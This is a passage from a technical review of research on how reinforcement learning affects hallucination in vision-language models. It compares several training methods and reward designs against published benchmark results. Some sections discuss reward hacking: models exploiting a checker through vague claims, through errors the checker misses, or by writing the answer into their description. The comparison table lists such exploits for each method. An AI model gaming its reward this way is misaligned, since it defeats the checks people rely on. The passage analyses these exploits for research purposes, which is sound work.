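Accuracy training reduced both obvious and elusive errors, but it reduced obvious ones faster, so elusive errors made up a larger share of those that remained. Elusive errors may have fallen more slowly because details that people find hard to check are also hard for models to learn.

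The stronger version, that training makes the model's own hallucinations harder to spot, rests on a study with ten participants. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B described the same images before training, after DAPO and after DAPO-V. Pang and colleagues picked 100 hallucinated sentences from each version, and the participants judged them without knowing which version had written them:

| Version | Hallucinations detected | Average time |
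| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70.0% | 12.39 seconds |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 13.15 seconds |
| DAPO-V | 77.2% | 11.84 seconds |

The 10-point fall after DAPO is suggestive but not conclusive. Pang and colleagues give no margin of error, and judgements of the same sentence are not independent. In the worst case, if all participants agreed about each sentence, the difference would have a standard error of about 6.7 points and could be due to chance. The 17-point gap between DAPO and DAPO-V would probably still be statistically significant in that case.

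The prompt also limits how far the study's results apply to normal use. The model was instructed to describe each image "boldly", to make "bold inferences" about blurry details and not to just say "unclear". This ruled out abstaining where a cautious model would abstain. The study also took the same number of hallucinations from each version, so it compares how noticeable they are, not how often a user would encounter one.

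## What correctness training does to hallucination

Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward usually raises accuracy on visual mathematics, but its effect on hallucination is mixed. Scores on hallucination benchmarks tend to change by only a few points, and the same model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Experiments with missing or swapped images help explain this by showing that much of the accuracy gain doesn't come from the training images.

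### Scores before and after training

In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with plain GRPO. Its score on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, rose from 63.7 to 69.3, but its scores fell on POPE and on VideoHallucer, a benchmark for hallucinations about videos. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the POPE score more, to 82.2, and cut the MathVista score to 54.7.

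*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 2.4 points on HallusionBench from training with a correctness reward after supervised training. Both stages trained Qwen3-VL-2B on Vision-SR1, a set of visual reasoning questions.

The table also includes two published reasoning models, R1-OneVision and Vision-R1. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had supervised training on written reasoning before reinforcement learning. Their HallusionBench scores come from *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026), and the other scores come from Pan and colleagues.

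| Training | Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | POPE | 84.4 | 83.6 | −0.8 |
| | VideoHallucer | 46.5 | 42.3 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, reinforcement learning after supervised training | HallusionBench | 61.2 | 63.6 | +2.4 |
| R1-OneVision, both stages | POPE | 84.4 | 83.1 | −1.3 |
| | VideoHallucer | 46.5 | 42.4 | −4.1 |
| | HallusionBench | 50.0 | 52.5 | +2.5 |
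| Vision-R1, both stages | POPE | 84.4 | 86.4 | +2.0 |
| | VideoHallucer | 46.5 | 44.2 | −2.3 |
| | HallusionBench | 50.0 | 49.5 | −0.5 |

The rows for the two published models don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the supervised stage could account for any of the changes. Tian and colleagues also took most of their baseline scores from other papers and a public leaderboard, so a difference of half a point means little.

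Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Through the Chain* that R1-OneVision and another reasoning model, MM-Eureka, hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AMBER, a set of over 15,000 yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. But Pang and colleagues found that ordinary DAPO improved most CHAIR and HallusionBench scores after training on questions close to what these benchmarks test.

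A small change on POPE may reflect how readily a model says "yes" rather than what it perceives. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compared models trained with preference optimization to their untrained versions, after adjusting each untrained version to say "yes" as often as the trained one. The accuracies then differed by at most 0.79 points, and the two versions gave the same answer to at least 94.1% of the questions, so training had mostly changed how readily the models said "yes". Nobody has shown that this also holds for GRPO, but a fall of 0.8 points is small enough to have the same explanation.

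### Training without the right image

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested whether models learn from the training images by taking them away. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on 2,100 problems from Geometry3K, which pairs geometry questions with diagrams. The reference answers and the reward stayed the same, but they corrupted the input in one of three ways:

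- They replaced every diagram with a blank image.
- They replaced every diagram with a random one from the dataset.
- They kept the diagram but removed the question and its conditions from the text, as far as rules could find them.

Most problems should be unsolvable under the first two conditions. A question might ask for the length of a side when only the diagram gives the other lengths. Yet every version of the training improved average accuracy on four benchmarks of visual mathematics, which the models took with the correct images:

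| Training input | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct image and text | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank image | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random image | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Training on corrupted data produced about half of the normal gain in the smaller model and 86% to 127% of it in the larger one, which shows that the correct diagrams contributed little to the larger model's improvement. Training on random images scored only 0.7 points higher than training on correct ones, too small a difference to show that wrong images are better.

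The result also held for two other training sets. With MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 math problems, the larger model scored 55.3 with correct images and 54.8 with blank ones. With CLEVR, which asks about simple geometric objects, it scored 51.9 with correct images and 52.4 with blank ones.

A model can learn from such problems because it sometimes answers them correctly anyway. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems correctly with a blank image. If all problems were equally hard, 40% of groups of five responses would contain at least one right answer and so produce an update. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these responses combine an invented diagram with sound reasoning and that the reward strengthens the reasoning. Most responses with invented content are wrong, so the update discourages them.

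The gains on MathVerse support this explanation. This benchmark poses the same kinds of problem with varying amounts of information in the text. After normal GRPO, the larger model improved by 5.0 points on the questions with the most text, but by only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two types that rely most on the diagram.

The trained models still used images during the test. Blanking the test images cut the smaller model's average score by 15.9 points before training and by 18.6 after normal GRPO. Training without useful images therefore doesn't produce a model that ignores images. A model that reasons better can make better use of the information in a diagram, even if it is no better at extracting it.

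Ye and colleagues found similar results on Geometry3K. Training on plain grey images recovered 52% of the normal gain at 3 billion parameters and 78% at 7 billion. Learning to format answers doesn't explain this, because the smaller model still recovered 51% of the gain on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a model trained on text alone averaged 56.3% on six multimodal benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for one trained with images.

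These experiments locate the source of the accuracy gains, but they don't measure hallucination in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues tested only on mathematical questions, so it is unclear whether their blank-image models would invent more objects when describing a photograph.

### When longer training makes reading worse

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training affects a model's ability to find and read things in an image. Each test item asks for the coordinates of a named point in two versions of a plot, which have different correct answers. A false coordinate is a hallucination, and the model must answer correctly for both versions, as with HallusionBench's question pairs.

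After 100 steps of training on Geometry3K, the 3-billion-parameter model had not improved meaningfully at this task. It had become better at reading the value of a point marked with an arrow, but training with grey images produced almost the same gain as training with real ones (13.8 points versus 14.3).

Two longer runs, of 400 steps with real images throughout, raised accuracy on Geometry3K from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3% but lowered accuracy on the paired plots from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. These runs also updated the vision encoder and used unfiltered questions, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the decline. The decline is not inevitable, since the 7-billion-parameter model, trained for the shorter period, improved by 3.5 points on the paired plots.

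### The medical study

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a similar trade-off in medical images. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original and two trained with correctness rewards, one on 23,000 text-only medical questions and the other on questions about images from the PMC-VQA dataset. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks three times, once with the right image, once with a grey rectangle, and once with a random image from the same benchmark.

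Their main measure, image sensitivity, is the probability that the answer changes when the image does:

$$\text{IS}=P\big[a_{\text{real}}\neq a_{\text{swapped}}\big]$$

Here $a_{\text{real}}$ is the answer with the correct image and $a_{\text{swapped}}$ is the answer with a random image. They also counted responses in which the written reasoning described something in the image but the answer stayed the same after the swap.

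| Measure | Original | Text-only training | Image training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy lost after the swap, in points | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Visual description, but same answer after the swap | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The fall in image sensitivity is better established than the rise in accuracy. The number of correct answers rose by only nine out of 400, with gains on two benchmarks and losses on the other two. Sensitivity fell on all four benchmarks, by 8.4 points overall, which is more than twice the standard error expected for samples of this size.

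The clearest case is PMC-VQA itself. Image training raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image (from 50% to 57%), but by 19 points with a random image (from 25% to 44%) or a grey one (from 29% to 48%). The model had evidently learned to answer many of the questions from their text.

But an unchanged answer doesn't always mean the model ignored the image, because a question like "Is the liver normal?" can have the same right answer for two different scans. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the two measures conflict. Sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, but the accuracy lost after a swap rose from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues attribute this rise to better use of patterns in the text. That is hard to accept, because the text is the same with both images, so such patterns should help equally with either one. The trained model may instead have changed fewer answers at random.

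### Three causes and three remedies

Pan and colleagues propose three reasons why GRPO led to more hallucination in their experiments, and a remedy for each.

A wrong description early in the reasoning can cause errors in every later step. One method therefore has the model decide which parts of the image matter and write a caption before it reasons. A separate language model then receives only the caption and the question, and the caption is rewarded if that model answers correctly.

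The second proposed cause is too little variety, with repeated success on easy questions making the model overconfident. To avoid this, they sample 64 responses to each question before training and keep the half of the questions whose responses vary most in reward.

The third is interference between examples. An update for one question can change the answers to an unrelated one if both depend on the parameters in a similar way. Pan and colleagues estimate this interference from the cosine similarity of the two examples' gradients in the final layer. They add a loss that pushes pairs apart if their similarity is above a threshold and pulls them together if it is below. The best threshold was 0.54.

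With all three remedies, the scores rose above those of both the original model and plain GRPO. The lower rows remove one remedy at a time:

| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4 | 46.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 |
| All three remedies | 88.7 | 50.8 |
| Without the caption stage and its reward | 85.2 | 47.6 |
| With the caption stage, but without its reward | 86.6 | 48.6 |
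| Without selecting questions | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| Without the loss against interference | 86.8 | 48.3 |

The remedies did not reduce mathematics performance, with a MathVista score of 69.4 compared with 69.3 for plain GRPO. The caption matters most. The table shows that the remedies help, but it does not establish that the three proposed causes produced the original decline. Writing a caption can help a model even if bad captions were not what made plain GRPO worse. Removing any single remedy also does not bring the decline back, since every reduced version still scores above the untrained model.

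### Longer reasoning and less attention to the image

Correctness training often teaches a model to reason at length, and the length itself may cause errors. Tian and colleagues tested this on three reasoning models, R1-OneVision, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. They interrupted the reasoning at commas, full stops or line breaks, added a sentence saying that time was up, and had the model answer immediately.

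In one example, Vision-R1 was asked how many white cats a photograph shows, and the right answer is four. With full reasoning, it described five cats and answered five, but when interrupted after describing two, it answered four.

Across the test sets, accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On HallusionBench and on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of Vision-R1's errors as perception errors, 33% as logic errors and 12% as knowledge errors. Stopping the reasoning earlier would have corrected more than half of the perception errors, and the ones it would have corrected made up 32% of all errors.

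That figure overstates what stopping early could achieve. Tian and colleagues count an error as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier stop. A model that wavers between two answers will often give the right one at some stop, but nobody knows in advance which stop that will be. The fall of about 2 points from the peak is a better measure of the problem's size.

They attribute the decline to what they call visual forgetting. In a sample response, the share of attention on the visual tokens fell steadily as the reasoning grew longer. Some of this drop is automatic, because attention weights add up to one and every new word takes a share. A more direct test inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, which raised Vision-R1's HallusionBench score from 49.5 to 51.8 and VLAA-Thinker's from 54.7 to 56.2. Inserting only a sentence such as "I need to see the image"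 raised the original scores to 50.5 and 55.2.

The written reasoning also contains more hallucinations than the answer that follows it, as Kong and colleagues found when they computed CHAIR for the two parts separately. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the grader reads the whole response or only the answer. Fang and colleagues found that most answers contained an invented object when the reasoning did, but almost never otherwise. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the errors, because a cluttered image can cause mistakes in both.

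Reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning became shorter during reinforcement learning on images. The training also doesn't always reduce attention to the image. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models trained as agents that act over many turns paid more attention to visual tokens after training and answered questions about their surroundings better. Probing showed little change in the vision encoder, but probes of the language model's layers became more accurate, so the models had learned to make better use of what the encoder already provided.

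### Weak credit for correct perception

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which could hold back perception in two ways. Descriptions of the image may be too short a part of the response to influence the update, or the reward may be too weak a signal of whether those descriptions are correct.

Wu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using pictures of Sudoku grids and graphs whose nodes the model must colour. The model first transcribes the picture and then solves the puzzle, so a program can check both parts. To measure reasoning alone, they gave the model a perfect transcription. In all four combinations of model and puzzle, reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than transcription.

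For one Qwen model, the transcription made up only about 2% of the tokens. But giving these tokens more weight lowered transcription accuracy, from 22.6% with standard training to 15.4% with a weight of 0.1 and 2.2% with a weight of 0.5.

The evidence better supported the second explanation. The reward's correlation with correct reasoning was between 0.65 and 1.00, but its correlation with correct transcription was only between 0.34 and 0.43, because a correct transcription goes unrewarded when the model makes a mistake in solving the puzzle. Giving the transcription tokens more weight only amplifies this poor signal.

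*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) finds the same imbalance across several models and algorithms. Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains where perception had more room for improvement and larger gains where reasoning was the bottleneck. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds the consistent changes in the middle and late layers of the language model. It concludes that training improves the link between vision and reasoning but doesn't improve perception uniformly.

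### Do complete training pipelines help?

Some researchers argue that the problem comes from a missing training stage. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly of text models, describes a disagreement about this. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after supervised training. In text models, hallucination usually means a false statement about the world, so neither result applies directly to images.

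The vision-language results only partly fit the first view. Pan and colleagues saw losses from GRPO, and Wu and colleagues saw a gain when reinforcement learning followed supervised training. But R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 had both stages, and each got better on one hallucination benchmark and worse on others. So the presence of a supervised stage doesn't by itself predict the outcome. The stage may help by teaching the model to describe the image before it reasons, or harm by teaching it to write at length.

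The demands of the training questions are a more convincing explanation, because Ye and colleagues changed the questions and kept the reward the same. They generated plots with many labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The model has to find that point before it can read the value, and the text gives no clue to either. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any in training. Training with grey images produced almost none of this improvement.

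Another version kept the images but added a caption from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned nearly the full reward in training, but after 30 steps it had improved by only 12.0 points on the crowded plots, compared with 32.3 without the caption. Training with images therefore helps less when the model can earn the reward more easily from the text.

Mixing these questions with ordinary ones also worked. After 30 steps, training on ordinary questions alone barely changed accuracy on the crowded plots (−1.0 points). A mixture with one third of the new questions raised it by 27.5 points, and the new questions alone raised it by 33.0. The mixture kept accuracy on ordinary questions at 51.9%, close to the untrained model's 50.9%, whereas training only on the new questions lowered it to 41.9%.

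The skill transferred to other tests of finding a named point in a plot, but much less to other formats. Scores changed by at most 5.3 points on a separate test with marked plots and on one with tables. Reducing invented objects in photographs would probably require questions about photographs that are just as hard to answer from the text. These are harder to produce because no program can generate the scene and its reference answer together.

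## Rewards that check the visual evidence

Developers can also keep ordinary questions and add a second reward that depends on the visual evidence, so that a right answer earns less if the model invented the evidence for it. The four main designs measure, respectively, how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty, whether individual claims about the image are true, whether a written description is enough to answer the question, and whether the model can answer simpler questions about the same image.

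### Rewarding the difference the image makes

If a model takes its answer from the image, it should be less certain without the image. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VES-RFT*, turn this idea into a reward. The training program computes the model's answer probabilities twice, once with the image and once without, and measures the uncertainty of each set as its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

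For a yes/no question, the entropy is 1 if the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and 0 if it is certain. The extra reward is the drop in entropy that the image causes, or zero if the entropy rises:

$$r_{\text{VES}}=\max(0,\ H_{\text{no image}}-H_{\text{image}})$$

Suppose the question is "Is there a dog at the bus stop?" and the photograph shows no dog:

| Probability of "yes" without the image | With the image | Entropy without | Entropy with | Extra reward |
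| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the second row, the image makes the model confident in a wrong answer, yet the extra reward is as high as in the first row. Hou and colleagues therefore add the extra reward to a correctness reward, with equal weight. The total is then 1.53 for the correct "no" in the first row and 0.53 for the wrong "yes" in the second.

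In the last row, the image overturns a strong language habit, which training against hallucination should encourage, but the extra reward is zero because the model is as certain as before. The correctness reward doesn't fix this problem. $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the probabilities have moved, would be 2.54 here. PaperNotes' *VES-RFT*, an online summary of the work, explains that the drop in entropy is a proxy for the information the image provides about the answer. The two are equal on average over many images, but not for each image.

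For yes/no questions, the extra reward may not affect the update. According to the formulas in the supplement to *VES-RFT*, this reward depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first answer token, regardless of which answer the model samples. Every response in the group therefore gets the same extra reward, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean. For captions, the extra reward varies because the program adds up the probabilities of object words along each caption.

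The correctness reward for a caption is $1-\text{CHAIR}_i-\text{CHAIR}_s$, with a minimum of 0. The flawed café description would get 1 − 0.4 − 0.5, or 0.1, while "A dog" would get 1. Training therefore directly optimizes the same metric that is later used to evaluate the model.

PaperNotes gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each reward alone and with both:

| Training | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | POPE accuracy |
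| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6 | 15.8 | 82.0 |
| Entropy reward only | 51.0 | 15.2 | 84.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 47.6 | 14.6 | 86.0 |
| Both | 42.8 | 14.0 | 87.0 |

Together, the two rewards lowered CHAIR_s by 12.8 points and CHAIR_i by 1.8, and raised POPE accuracy by 4.92. The correctness reward alone lowered CHAIR_s by 8.0 and raised POPE accuracy by 4.0. Adding the entropy reward helped captions much more than POPE, as one would expect if it cancels out for yes/no questions.

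About 4.2 of the 4.9 points gained on POPE come from the model recognizing objects it used to overlook, rather than from reduced hallucination. Its share of "yes" answers rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, and half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the model recognized 82% of the present objects after training, up from 74%, while the share of absent objects for which it wrongly answered "yes" fell only from 9.6% to 8.2%.

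On AMBER's description task, the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned fell by only one point for LLaVA and two for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the captions did not improve simply by leaving objects out. The method also adds little computation, since it needs one extra pass without the image during training and nothing afterwards.

*Staying VIGILant* (2026) uses a similar contrast in preference training. It blocks the text's access to the visual tokens and penalizes the model if a good response remains just as likely. In all such methods, a model can widen the gap between the two conditions by getting worse without the image instead of better with it. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a related failure. Its loss includes a term that rewards a difference between the model's outputs for the full image and for a partly masked one, and some models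 increased this difference until training collapsed. Giving the term more weight made collapse more likely, while penalizing high entropy in both outputs prevented it.

### Lowering the credit of single claims

The entropy reward still gives one number to a whole response, so a mention of an invented dog gets the same advantage as the correct colour beside it. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a second model, Perceval, to tell false claims from correct ones. Perceval receives the image, the question and the response, checks the claims about the image one by one, and quotes any it finds false. To train it, they collected responses from ordinary vision-language models, mostly to questions about small objects in large images, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the errors.

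During GRPO, a program looks up the returned wording in the response and lowers the advantage of those tokens:

$$A'_{i,t}=A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a false claim and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the umbrella example, where two of eight responses are right, "dog" gets an advantage of +1.56 instead of +1.73 in a right response, and −0.64 instead of −0.58 in a wrong one.

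So a right response still reinforces its invented dog, with 90% of the usual credit. But the penalty can change the total. If the dog appears in one right response and three wrong ones of equal length, the pushes cancel out without the penalty and add up to −0.35 with it. If it appears in both right responses and three wrong ones, the total falls from +1.73 to +1.21 but stays positive. If all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero and so is the penalty, even if every response mentions the dog.

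A stronger penalty doesn't solve this. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 78.5 on V*, a test of finding small objects, compared with 83.3 at 0.1 and 80.1 without a penalty. Min and colleagues suggest that the flagged passages also contain harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, which a strong penalty suppresses too.

They compared their method with plain GRPO at two model sizes:

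| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V* | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| BLINK | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Most scores rose, but V* has only 191 questions, so the 7-billion-parameter model's gain there is four more right answers. Plain GRPO had already raised the model's V* score from 62.3 to 84.3. None of the tests is a hallucination benchmark. Min and colleagues don't state how much computation Perceval adds, which must be considerable because it writes out an analysis of every response it checks. They used Perceval only for perception questions, and plain GRPO for the rest.

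To test for reward hacking, they tracked the share of responses in which Perceval found a false claim, which fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that the share would have kept falling if the model had been learning to deceive Perceval. This is weak evidence, because the measure includes only the false claims that Perceval detects. The model could have replaced those with false claims that Perceval misses, and the curve would look the same. A continued fall could also have reflected real improvement. The most obvious way to exploit the checker is to be vague, since a claim like "something may be standing nearby" is hard to prove false.

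Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, test token-level credit on hallucination itself. They train models to describe images from COCO-Stuff, whose stored object labels and captions take the place of a second model. The model in training scores each token of its own response twice, once under normal conditions and once with the labels and captions in its input. The ratio

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\text{probability of the token with the labels}}{\text{probability of the token without them}}$$

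is low for a word that the labels don't support. Suppose the labels cut the probability of "dog" from 30% to 10%, a ratio of 1/3, and the average ratio in the response is 1. In a response with a positive advantage, "dog" then gets a third of the usual credit. In one with a negative advantage, it gets three times the usual blame. Words that the labels support get extra credit and less blame. The weights apply only if the response is also better, or also worse, than the group average on hallucination alone. Otherwise, all tokens count equally.

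For Qwen3-VL-4B, Li and colleagues compared this with GRPO using the same reward for whole responses:

| Training | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | AMBER coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.0 | 10.3 | 74.2 |
| GRPO, equal token weights | 45.3 | 10.3 | 71.5 |
| SARGO | 34.7 | 5.8 | 76.2 |

The last two rows differ only in their token weights, so this is good evidence that finer-grained credit can reduce invented objects without making descriptions less complete. The method depends on labels, and a real object without a label could lose credit as if the model had invented it.

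*VL-Calibration* adjusts token-level penalties without labels or a second model. When a response is wrong, it gives larger penalties to tokens about which the model had little visual certainty. This discourages blind guesses, but it penalizes confident mistakes less.

### A description that must be sufficient

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the model check itself. Each response contains a description of the image, then the reasoning, then the answer. Training adds a second attempt at the question:

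1. The grader compares the answer with the reference answer as usual.
2. The program gives the same model the question and the description, but not the image.
3. If the model reaches the reference answer again, it earns a second reward.

Without the small format reward, the second reward is

$$r_{\text{visual}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer from the description is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

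For the question about the umbrella's colour, "A woman waits under a blue umbrella" would pass, but the model could only guess the colour from "A woman waits under an umbrella". The program computes a separate advantage for each reward and weights the two equally in the update.

This reward tests whether a description is enough to answer from, not whether it is true. "A woman and her dog wait under a blue umbrella" also passes, so the reward does not penalize the invented dog. The published loss also differs from the stated aim, because it applies the second advantage to the tokens of the second attempt. Read literally, it trains the model to answer from a description and leaves the description itself to the ordinary correctness reward.

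Li and colleagues trained a correctness-only version on the same 47,000 examples. The averages cover seven benchmarks, including HallusionBench:

| Model | HallusionBench: before | Correctness only | Vision-SR1 | Average: before | Correctness only | Vision-SR1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
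| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The second reward added 0.9 to 2.3 points on HallusionBench. Any one of these gains could be chance, but all three models improved. The jump from 27.1 to 67.4 is probably partly because many of the untrained model's answers failed because of their format, since Pang and colleagues measured 64.2 for the same untrained model.

Li and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its description insufficient. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, this rate was 8.4% with the second reward and 9.1% without it for the 3-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, it was 8.7% in both cases. By this measure, the reward hardly made the models' answers more dependent on their descriptions.

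The extra attempt lengthened a 20-step test run from 10.5 to 13 hours, or about 24%. It required no additional model.

The simplest way to cheat is to write the answer into the description. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, call this answer shortcutting and add a language model that looks for it. Their reward for a description is

$$r=(1-\ell)\,\bar s$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the description gives away the answer and $\bar s$ is the share of right answers that the model reaches from it. The check makes sense for a geometry problem, where the lengths in the diagram differ from the final result. It makes less sense for the umbrella, because "blue" is both the evidence and the answer.

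This method does apply the reward to the description's own tokens. For the first 40 of 200 steps, the model has to answer from descriptions alone, because otherwise it tended to ignore them and use the image. On eight reasoning benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.6, compared with 45.5 for GRPO and 47.4 for DAPO on the same data. Perception errors on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, fell by 39.2% from the untrained model's level, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. The method takes more computation because the model generates four descriptions per question and eight answers for each description.

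Miao and colleagues also tested the published Vision-SR1-7B, which averaged 44.9, slightly below their own GRPO model. The two models had different training data, so the result doesn't contradict the gains in the table above.

### Perception questions as a gate

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes PEARL, a method that tests a model's perception before the model attempts the main question. PEARL starts with a checklist for every training example. GPT-4.1 writes the checklist from the image, the question and the reference answer, using short questions about details that matter for the solution. For a chart, one of these questions could ask for the height of a bar.

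A training step then has four parts:

1. The model answers the whole checklist five times without writing out its reasoning.
2. A rule-based grader calculates $\bar R_p$, the average share of right answers.
3. If $\bar R_p$ is 0, the program skips the main question.
4. Otherwise, the model writes five responses to the main question, and the program multiplies their advantages by $\min(\bar R_p,\,0.5)$.

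The checklist answers also get a GRPO update of their own, with a weight of 0.1.

One right checklist answer is enough to open the gate, even though the model gives 20 answers when there are four questions and five attempts. The multiplier is then only 0.05, so the main question has little influence. A model that gets half of the checklist right receives the same multiplier as one that gets all of it right.

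A bigger limitation is that the multiplier is the same for every response to a question. If two responses reach the right answer, but one describes the chart correctly and the other invents a bar, both get the same advantage. PEARL gives more weight to images the model can read, but it doesn't check what each response says about them.

Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time to GRPO, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic:

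| Training | Average |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| with updates on the checklist | 45.8 |
| with a question filter and no $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalty | 46.7 |
| with the gate and the multiplier | 47.9 |

The changes in the third row account for 0.9 points of the 3.7-point gain, and they have little to do with visual evidence. The gate and multiplier add 1.2 points. They seem to need the checklist updates, because the average was only 44.8 when those updates had zero weight. On two other training sets, PEARL beat correctness-only training by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

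The average fell from 47.9 to 45.5 with longer checklists, in which GPT-4.1's questions covered a detailed description of the image instead of the details relevant to the problem. Checking only the relevant details may be the right choice for accuracy, but it leaves the rest of the image unchecked, and a model might invent objects there.

PEARL took less training time than DAPO, partly because it skips questions when the gate stays closed. Zhang and colleagues don't compare its time with plain GRPO's. The checklists also require a call to GPT-4.1 for each example. A model could pass some checks without using the image. For example, a sample checklist in the instructions to GPT-4.1 includes a question about where the diagonals of a rhombus meet, and the answer is "O", the usual textbook label for that point.

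### Comparing the designs

| Method | Who supplies the check | Added computation | How a model could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VES-RFT | the model itself, with stored labels for correctness | one pass without the image | becoming less certain without the image; writing short captions |
| Perceval | a second model | a written analysis of each checked response | vague claims, or errors the checker misses |
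| Vision-SR1 | the model itself, with the reference answer | about 24% more time | putting the answer in the description |
| PEARL | stored questions and answers from GPT-4.1 | five sets of checklist answers per question | guessing the checklist answers |

All four papers compare their method with correctness-only training on the same data, although VES-RFT's correctness reward for captions already checks for invented objects. Only VES-RFT and Vision-SR1 include hallucination benchmarks in these comparisons. The Perceval and PEARL comparisons show higher accuracy, and it is plausible to infer that the models also hallucinate less.

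A check that relies on the model itself can repeat the model's mistakes. If the model identifies every dark blue umbrella as black, seeing the image will raise its confidence in "black", and its own description will lead it to "black" again. Both methods need the reference answer to reveal the error. A second model may catch it if it doesn't have the same weakness. Stored labels are the most independent check, but they cover only what someone recorded.

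VES-RFT and SARGO achieved the clearest reductions in invented objects, but both trained with the kind of object labels that CHAIR uses for scoring. So some of their improvement may come from the models learning which objects CHAIR counts.

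## Rewards for long image descriptions

Training a model only on questions with short answers makes it worse at describing images. When Sarch and colleagues left the captioning and instruction category out of Vero's training data, the model gave terse answers, which lowered its score on such tasks from 64.8 to 26.8. Adding guidelines to the system prompt raised the score only to 47.7. The score reached 70.6 when they included the category in training and used a language model to score the open-ended answers.

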